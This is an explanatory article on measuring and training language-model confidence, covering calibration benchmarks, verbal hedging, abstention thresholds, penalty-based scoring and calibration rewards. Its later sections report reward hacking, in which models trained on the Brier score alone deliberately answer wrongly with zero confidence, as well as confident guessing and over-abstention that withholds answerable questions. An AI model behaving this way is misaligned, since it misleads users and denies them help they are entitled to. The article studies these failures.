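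When the test first came out, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee et al., 2025) reported significantly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. By late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The lowest calibration error was 20, for a model that answered 46.5% correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries, had an accuracy of 46.1% but no published calibration error.

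Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article gives Scale's figures for several models as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds, for comparison, the error each model would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence, which is roughly its share of wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | about 54 |
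| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | about 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | about 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | about 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | about 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was barely better calibrated than a system that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was much better calibrated, with nearly the same accuracy. A falling calibration error can be misleading, because a model that always assigns 100% confidence can halve its calibration error by getting half as many questions wrong, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

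These figures probably overstate how badly the models would do on everyday questions. Contributors could only submit questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which favours questions where models are confidently wrong. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that around 30% of the answer key for the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the test's makers partly replicated this finding. As with the trivia questions, errors in the key make models look more overconfident than they are.

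The same Gemini model was much better calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where it got 83% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.086, or about nine points. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, and GPT-5, at its standard setting, had 0.067. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models. The two tests use slightly different formulas, but that can't plausibly explain the difference between nine points and 51. A correction fitted to Gemini's answers on the easier test would barely reduce its overconfidence on the harder one.

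*ConfidenceBench* also shows that the Brier score combines a model's accuracy with how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103. If each had always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy, Gemini (83% accurate) would have scored 0.143 and Opus (76%) would have scored 0.182. Opus's confidence figures therefore improved on the constant by about twice as much as Gemini's, and Gemini made up the difference by getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.247 it would have scored with a constant figure equal to its accuracy.

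Models with the same average calibration error can differ widely on their most confident answers, which are usually the ones that matter most. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence in levels. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12, but at the top confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12. An application that accepted only top-level answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's ratings far more than Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 0.13 with an accuracy of only 41%, so a model can be decently calibrated without being good at the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and an older DeepSeek model had errors above 0.4.

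A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly used the lower part of the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recorded 123 answers that the model gave with confidence of 90% or more. The model's mean confidence in these answers was 98.5%, but its accuracy was 82.9%, so 21 were wrong. In a second condition, with the evidence buried, the model gave five answers with confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of them were wrong. Low confidence was a good warning when it appeared, but another 22 wrong answers had confidence of 90% or more. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

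The signal is weaker but still present on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each conjecture before attempting it. An audit removed 13 conjectures, and the AUROC on the remaining 87 was 0.714. That is well above chance for forecasts made in advance, especially since the selection had already excluded conjectures with an estimated chance below 50%.

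The Center for AI Safety treats overconfidence as a safety issue in its own right. One of the six tests in its Risk Index measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Because a model's calibration figures vary so much between tests, this test is better evidence of its calibration on very hard questions than of its calibration in general.

### What the benchmarks leave out

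Devic and colleagues think the problem is broader than the choice of one test. They reviewed 40 methods for measuring uncertainty in language models and the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the papers on those methods. They argued that good results on those benchmarks are weak evidence that a method helps anyone.

Seventeen of the 22 benchmarks consist of factual or common-sense questions, and 15 offer a fixed set of options, which real users almost never do. Only six are meaningfully connected to a task that someone might bring to a chatbot. Trivia questions don't qualify because the people who need the answers are mostly quiz contestants, who aren't allowed to use a chatbot. Only two benchmarks, both built from real Google searches, combine a real task with realistic questions and enough difficulty that a person would want help. A bad decision would do no harm in any of the 22.

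Devic and colleagues also complain that hardly anyone has checked whether a low ECE helps people decide when to trust an answer, as it is supposed to. Evidence from older kinds of prediction software casts doubt on this assumption. In a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people did better with advice whose confidence was deliberately uncalibrated. Devic and colleagues want researchers to find out whether the usual scores correlate with the performance of people using the system. They cite two scores for machine-written text as precedents. ROUGE, used for summaries, turned out to agree with human judgement, while BLEU, used for translations, at times agreed poorly.

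One argument for keeping the benchmarks is that they are cheaper and faster than studies with human participants. A developer can compare twenty methods on thousands of trivia questions overnight, whereas a human study takes months and may be out of date when the next model appears. Another is that the field is young and needs simple groundwork before complex evaluations. Devic and colleagues answer that early habits can set a field's direction. They note that researchers in explainable AI spent years on technical measures before experiments showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. They also expect a badly tested system that loses its users' trust to cost more in the long run.

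Both sides seem to be right about different uses. If software alone acts on the confidence, for instance by withholding every answer below 80%, then calibration and discrimination on the relevant questions are close to what the developer needs to know, and Devic and colleagues accept that the usual scores may already be useful there. If a person acts on it, bad scores can show that a signal is useless, since a figure that is 98% for right and wrong answers alike won't help anyone however it is displayed. But good scores don't show that the signal will help the person. The easy improvement is to change the test questions. FolkTexts, for example, uses US census records to ask about individuals, and people with identical recorded features often have different outcomes, so it tests whether a model can express aleatoric uncertainty. An organisation can go further and build a small benchmark from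 its own users' queries.

### Whether the words match the confidence

All of these scores require a number, but many answers express doubt only in words. Faithful expression, which is how well the certainty of the wording matches the model's measurable confidence, therefore needs a separate test.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed one in 2024, in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* A second language model reads the answer and estimates how probable a reader would think the claim, going by the wording alone. This is the answer's decisiveness. The researchers then sample the model repeatedly and take the share of samples that don't contradict the claim as its confidence. For a single claim, the faithfulness score is

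faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The birthday that came up in six of ten samples has a confidence of 0.6. "She was born on 10 September" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.6. "She was probably born on 10 September" might have a decisiveness of 0.7 and would score 0.9. Too much hedging also lowers the score. If the model gives the same date in all ten samples, "it might possibly be 10 September" scores badly.

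A plain average would give a misleadingly high score to a model that never hedges if most of its questions were easy. The researchers therefore averaged the score across confidence levels, giving each level equal weight. On that scale, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of the time answered decisively even when their sampled answers conflicted. Prompts that asked for hedging produced some hedges, but these matched the measured confidence poorly.

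*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to many more models and found the same general failure. Ordinary prompts improved faithfulness only slightly, and some techniques for matching confidence to accuracy made the wording less faithful. Prompts based on human metacognition (people's awareness of what they know) improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers 83% of the time.

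A high faithfulness score doesn't mean an answer is right, since an "honest mistake" can score a perfect 1. The score also depends on the second model interpreting "probably" much as the eventual reader will. It is most useful alongside the other three scores, for checking whether the answer's wording conveys the doubt the developer has measured.

### A checklist before accepting a confidence signal

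1. Collect several hundred answers to real questions from the people who will use the system. Have someone recheck the confident answers that the marking counts as wrong.
2. Keep some of the marked answers out of any recalibration, and compute the scores on those.
3. Compare the Brier score with that of a constant figure equal to the system's accuracy. Reject a signal that does no better.
4. Count how many errors turn up among the least confident answers, taking as many as the staff or users could realistically check.
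5. Look at the most confident answers separately, and decide how many errors among them would be acceptable.
6. Repeat the check for each language, subject and user group with enough answers to measure.
7. If the reader will see words, test whether the wording follows the measured confidence.
8. Record the model version and the exact prompt, and run the whole check again when either changes.

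## Setting the rule for answering, hedging, asking or declining

Once a developer has checked the confidence figures, the system needs a rule for acting on them. The simplest rule is to answer when confidence is above a threshold and decline otherwise. The right threshold depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one.

### From the cost of an error to a threshold

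Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and declining earns 0. If the system's confidence *p* is accurate, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for *L* = 1, 75% for *L* = 3 and 90% for *L* = 9. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* links the idea to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970.

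An organisation that struggles to choose a value for *L* can ask how many right answers it would give up to avoid one wrong answer. For example, a library that would leave three correct birthdays out of its catalogue to keep out one false birthday has an *L* of 3.

Suppose a model is 60% sure that the answer is 10 September. In a pub quiz that deducts nothing for errors, the penalty *L* is 0, so the model should answer, even with a 1-in-365 guess. For an engraved plaque, where a mistake means paying for a new one, *L* might be 9. The expected score is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model should decline.

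The same contrast holds for a whole set of answers, such as those from the recalibrated system, which gives 60 dates at 80% confidence and 40 at 50%, and is right at exactly those rates.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 | Declines all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pub quiz) | 0% | 68 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 (plaque) | 90% | −220 | −60 | 0 |

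If a developer set the threshold at 75% for everyone, the result in every row would be the one in the "only the 60" column. The quiz team would lose 20 right answers for no benefit, and the engraver would engrave 12 wrong plaques.

Even a single question can have more than one *L*. Kalai and colleagues mention signs that state how much a lift can carry, where overstating the limit is worse than understating it, a difference that a single threshold can't represent.

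### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A benchmark that counts only right answers sets *L* to 0, so the best response is never to decline. Kalai and colleagues centred their 2025 preprint on this point, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Their formal argument is that, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one of them has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero.

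If two models have the same knowledge, but one declines when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on every such test. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and the model they release, so they favour the guesser. The theorem on rare facts from the same work explains why a freshly pretrained model makes things up, and this argument explains why later training has not stopped it.

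Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

In the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues published on OpenAI's website, o4-mini gets 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer, more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong. Accuracy doesn't penalize errors, so it ranks o4-mini higher. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75*L* and 22 − 26*L*, which are equal at *L* = 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who minds an error even a twentieth as much as they value a right answer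 should therefore prefer the newer model. At *L* = 1, the scores are −51 and −4, so even the cautious model does slightly worse than one that declines every question and scores 0.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Negative marking is an old way to discourage guessing, and some hallucination tests already use it. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric, and they want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to adopt it. They doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many more tests that reward guessing.

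An open rubric might add to each question that "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", and that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Partial credit for abstaining can have the same effect as a penalty for errors. If abstaining earns 75% credit and an error earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A 3-point penalty for errors, with 0 for abstaining, sets the same threshold.

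The argument for stating the penalty is partly about fairness. No single level of caution is best for every penalty, so a developer who doesn't know the penalty has to guess how cautious the examiner wants the model to be. If the test states the penalty, one model can do best under all of them by adjusting its caution to each. Kalai and colleagues point to human exams that have deducted marks for errors and explained the marking scheme in their instructions, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

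The *Nature* case study tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a consistency check that reduces hallucinations. With this check, a model answers each question twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues ran four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell below shows the average score without the check and then with it.

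| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring but raised every score under open rubrics. A developer trying to rank higher on a leaderboard that uses ordinary scoring would therefore leave it out. The gains in the "no penalty" column came from a different use of the check. When the model's two answers differed, the software had it pick the better one instead of declining, which was possible only because the question said there was no penalty for guessing.

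Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour without any check. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 if the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 if it did. In a separate rerun of the comparison between OpenAI's two small models, GPT-5-mini's ordinary accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and scored 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

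At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four frontier models scored below zero without the check. With one exception, they declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

The case study shows that open rubrics would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations, but it can't show that developers would respond. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary questions are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess confidently whenever the prompt doesn't mention a penalty. A test with hidden penalties fitted to each situation could measure whether a model identifies dangerous questions without being told, although someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

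Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers show some signs of adoption. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and Kalai and colleagues suggest adding that rule to the benchmark prompts. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea outside benchmarks by stating the payoffs in the prompt of a model in use.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

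The most direct challenge to open rubrics is *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026). Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording from the *Nature* article. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with their answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

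With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the models declined 5.5 points less often at the higher threshold, when they should have declined more often. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed level of confidence in the answer could justify.

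The models barely followed the rule even when the prompt included the probability that they were right. Moon added this probability next to a proposed answer and the threshold, to test whether lacking it explained the problem. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and decision. The models' stated confidence stayed steady as the penalty grew, but they did not decline to answer when the penalty called for it.

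Moon's models are much smaller than the models in the *Nature* study, which did respond to the stakes, so his results don't refute the proposal for frontier models. But they show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model's decisions depend on the penalty. An evaluator has to vary the threshold and check whether the decisions change with it.

An application builder can avoid the problem by keeping the threshold out of the prompt. The model answers every question, and ordinary software shows the answer only if a recalibrated confidence figure meets the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never let more answers through. When Moon did this with P(True), the software showed 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Another option is to train the model with rewards based on the threshold.

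A builder who can't add such software can still measure how cautious the model already is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to how often a model declines at each level of confidence, adjusting for question difficulty. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence level at which it is equally likely to answer or decline.

### Between answering and declining

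With a threshold, a system either shows an answer or withholds it. It can often do better by giving a partial answer. Suppose the model's confidence is 60% for 10 September, 30% for 3 July and 10% for 15 June.

A hedged answer, such as "probably 10 September", leaves the decision to the reader. This is its main advantage over any fixed rule, because a quiz team and an engraver can each decide whether that is certain enough for their purpose. Hedging works only if they read "probably" roughly as intended.

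The answer "10 September or 3 July" covers 90% of the probability. That helps someone who can check both dates in a parish register, but it's little use to someone who needs one date for a form.

A partial answer leaves out the detail that is in doubt. All three dates fall in June or later, so "not before June" is as safe as the model's information allows. A reader who only wants to know how old the scientist was when she won a prize in March needs nothing more, and "I don't know" would have withheld that useful information.

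Right-or-wrong marking gives these replies no credit for being honest about doubt, and open rubrics only partly fix this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined is too crude because it ignores the size of an error and the degree of doubt. They also warn that explicit probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

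When the doubt comes from the question, the system can ask the user what they meant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends this for instructions with several valid readings. Suppose 70% of people who ask when "Curie" was born mean Marie, and the model knows both dates. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses *L*, guessing Marie scores 0.7 − 0.3*L* on average. Asking first scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for interrupting the user. Asking beats guessing when *c* is below 0.3 × (1 + *L*), so the more a wrong answer matters, the more interruption is justified. For a question this short, giving both birth dates is better than either. Asking makes more sense when covering every reading would take pages, as with a travel plan.

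*CLAIM* (2026) warns that needless questions interrupt a conversation and make it worse for the user, and it uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to ask. Li, Ding and colleagues address which questions to ask in *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs* (ACL 2026). They argue that a model learning without interaction has a calibration error that never falls to zero, and report that interaction reduces this error in practice. Their method picks the clarifying questions that most improve calibration, and they report that it makes answers more reliable. These results don't show how the exchange affects the person reading the answers.

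### What clarifying questions do to the reader

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people in *Is That Clear?* (November 2026). Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, with a list of firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's recommendation followed their answers. The other half got a recommendation straight away. In both groups, one of the three recommendations met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that participants could install themselves, as they wished, but that would arrive after the deadline.

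| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied, and participants asked for fewer changes based on taste. They also felt less need to double-check and accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty, so underreliance fell and overreliance rose. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so participants hardly got better at telling them apart.

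The effect was strongest when the assistant had asked about the part of the recommendation that contained the fault. Participants accepted 60% of these recommendations, compared with 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic they have discussed as settled. They can't separate this from the effect of people seeing their own preferences reflected in the text, because the questions produced both. Participants also didn't bear the consequences of their choices, and the faults were broken requirements, not factual errors. In the pilot, only one of 21 people spotted a planted factual error, while six spotted a broken requirement.

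Designers should run extra checks on answers that follow a clarifying question. A system that asks which Curie the user meant can still get a date wrong after the user replies, and the user may then be less likely to look it up.

### The cost of declining too often

Making a model more cautious also removes some right answers, and the accuracy and penalty scores in the *Nature* case study allow a rough estimate of how many. Per 100 questions, the consistency check removed about 32 of Grok 4's errors and 13 of its right answers, which is worthwhile for anyone whose *L* is above about 0.4. For Gemini 3 Pro, which made fewer errors to begin with, the check removed 19 errors and 10 right answers, so *L* has to be above about 0.5. As models become more accurate, a crude check is likely to remove more right answers for each error it prevents.

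A badly worded instruction can do far more harm. When Moon told the small models to guess, they got about 47% of the questions right on average. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, they got only about 6% right. The line prevented nearly all of the errors, but also most of the right answers. The external threshold let through about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is clearly the better result at *L* = 1, the penalty that a 50% threshold implies.

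More capable models also decline too often, though less drastically. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated hallucinations on a 50-item test, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items. The test is small and the models are old, but the result shows why a report of zero hallucinations should also state how many answerable items the model declined.

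### When the confidence is wrong

The threshold formula assumes that *p* is accurate. Suppose the penalty is 5, so the threshold is 83%, and a system produces 60 dates, each with a claimed 90% chance of being right. Under the rule, the system shows them all. If only 80% are right, the 48 right dates earn 48 points and the 12 wrong ones lose 60, for a net score of −12, compared with 0 for showing nothing. Recalibration would have lowered the claimed 90% to below the threshold, and the system would have withheld all 60 dates.

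Recalibration can fail when the questions change. Moon fitted the correction on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75%, the software showed 29% of the answers and scored below a system that declined everything. The number of marked answers used to fit the correction also matters. With one of the models, the software scored below the system that declined everything when the correction was fitted on 100 questions, and slightly above it when fitted on 200.

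No threshold catches an "honest mistake". If the model is 95% sure of a false birthday, the date passes even the engraver's 90% threshold.

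## Training the model to state its confidence

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on feedback about its own answers. This post-training makes the model more useful but often makes its confidence less reliable. It can also teach the model to state how likely its answers are to be right. The choice of reward matters because some rewards have taught models to decline every question, and others have taught them to give wrong answers on purpose.

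### How ordinary post-training affects confidence

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident, and reward models tend to score those answers higher, perhaps because a rater can easily see a hedge but often can't check a fact such as a birthday.

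On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, according to OpenAI's technical report (2023). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, software marks the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) found that this training hurts calibration, and attributed the harm to a reward that doesn't penalise guessing.

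Tan, Lin and colleagues (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026) trained the same small model with each of eight rewards that give no incentive to answer wrongly. The version rewarded only for right answers was the most overconfident. Among the large recent models in the tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly overconfident, while DeepSeek Flash understated its confidence when asked in a second call. Those tests compare finished models, so they can't show how much of either error comes from post-training.

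The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't teach either norm, because it gives equally correct answers the same score whether they are hedged or confident.

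### Labelling examples by what the model knows

The simplest way to teach a model to express doubt is to show it examples, but the right amount of doubt depends on the model. "I'm not sure" is a good reply to a question about someone's birthday only if the model can't reliably give the correct date, so the developer has to test the model before writing the examples.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They sorted the problems by type, measured how often GPT-3 solved each type, and used that rate as the target confidence. If GPT-3 solved 60% of one type, the target was 60% for every problem of that type, whether or not it had solved that particular problem. The trained model stayed moderately well calibrated on kinds of arithmetic that were not in the training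 examples.

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, labels each question separately. The model answers every training question once, and software compares the answer with the reference. The training example ends with "I am sure" if they match and "I am unsure" otherwise. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these examples.

A label based on a single attempt is noisy. If the model gives the right birthday six times in ten, the example has a 60% chance of being labelled "sure". Over many similar questions, the model can learn to give the word "sure" a probability of about 0.6, which is useful to software that reads token probabilities. But a reader sees only the more likely word, which would be "sure" whether its probability was 60% or 99%.

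The labels also go out of date. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the labels apply only to the version of the model that answered the questions and are costly to collect. If later training teaches the model a person's birthday, the old label still trains it to be unsure of that date. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by grading the answers the model gives as it learns.

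### A reward for honest confidence

Damani et al. call their method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model reasons about the question and about its own uncertainty, then gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = *y* − (*y* − *q*)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

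*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

In the last form, only (*q* − *p*)² depends on the stated confidence *q*. This term is smallest, at zero, when *q* = *p*, so the model scores highest when it states its confidence honestly, and its average score is then *p*². For *p* = 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, stating 100% scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, and stating 50% scores 0.45.

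The expected reward is also highest for the answer the model is most sure of, because *p*² rises with *p*. If the model is 60% sure of 10 September and 30% sure of 3 July, and states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first date and 0.09 for the second.

The table compares this reward with the usual one and with that of TruthRL, a method that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

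| Reply | Correctness only | TruthRL | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 60% sure | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| "I don't know" (0% sure under RLCR) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 60% sure | 0 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, 100% sure | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Of the three, only RLCR puts all five replies in the order that OpenAI's Model Spec gives them.

On a range of datasets, RLCR substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Damani et al. report that it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and separate classifiers trained to score finished answers. They also improved accuracy by using the stated confidence to weight several answers to the same question. However, *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of question was often still high, and that a model could give high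 confidence to several contradictory answers. If a model is 80% sure that the answer is 10 September in one attempt and 70% sure that it is 3 July in another, at least one figure must be too high.

A second research group, He, He and colleagues (2026), has since trained models with RLCR to compare it with its own method. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports results on eight benchmarks for Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Pooled accuracy was 57.4% with RLCR and 58.2% with ordinary training for the smaller model, and 64.2% and 64.0% for the larger. These results support the claim that RLCR reduces accuracy little or not at all. The group also withheld answers whose confidence fell below each of ten thresholds, from 0% to 90%, and scored the rest with a penalty matched to the threshold. RLCR scored 0.235 against 0.167 for ordinary training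 at the smaller size, and 0.236 against 0.195 at the larger.

### When a wrong answer pays

RLCR's reward needs its correctness term to keep the model from deliberately answering wrongly. Without that term, the reward is −(*y* − *q*)², where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model that has probability *p* of being correct and states *p* as its confidence gets an average reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.21 at *p* = 0.7. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers with a confidence of 0 gets the maximum reward of 0 and is also perfectly calibrated.

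Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score alone on four datasets, and its accuracy ended at 0.03% or lower in every difficulty group. A model trained this way may reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so reporting only its calibration error would make it look excellent.

Giving the Brier score too much weight causes a less obvious failure. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its chance of success *p* has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. With a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.12, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence, which scores 0. The table gives accuracy on questions from which the researchers had randomly removed two source passages, so the model sometimes had to rely on memory.

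| Reward | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier score only | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The double weight reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. A logarithmic reward, which favors failing on purpose when the model's chance of being right is below about 65%, reduced accuracy even further, to 20%, 6% and 2%. The effect of the double weight varied by dataset, however, from almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems to nearly zero accuracy on another. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the failure occurs.

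RLCR gives a model little reward for improving on questions it almost always gets wrong. If the model states its true chance of success, *p*, its expected reward is *p*², so raising that chance from 2% to 4% adds only 0.0012, compared with 0.02 under the ordinary reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the expected reward *p* + *p*², so the model still gains from improving on very hard questions.

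A developer can also choose which way the model should err. RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. When the true probability is 70%, claiming 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with claiming 70%, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05. Models trained with rewards of this kind tended to be less confident, which could suit a medical application. But on one set of mathematics problems, this reward cut accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%.

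### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can also teach the model to decline to answer when its confidence is too low, without stating a number. TruthRL's penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. The "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 sets the same threshold. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties. TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation both fix the penalty during training, so an organisation must use a different model if it needs a different threshold.

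Such rewards can also teach a model to decline every question. Che and colleagues explain how this happens. If a model starts by answering nearly every question and its guesses lose points on average, training makes it less likely to answer. The model uses largely the same parameters for all questions, so it also becomes less likely to answer the ones it would get right.

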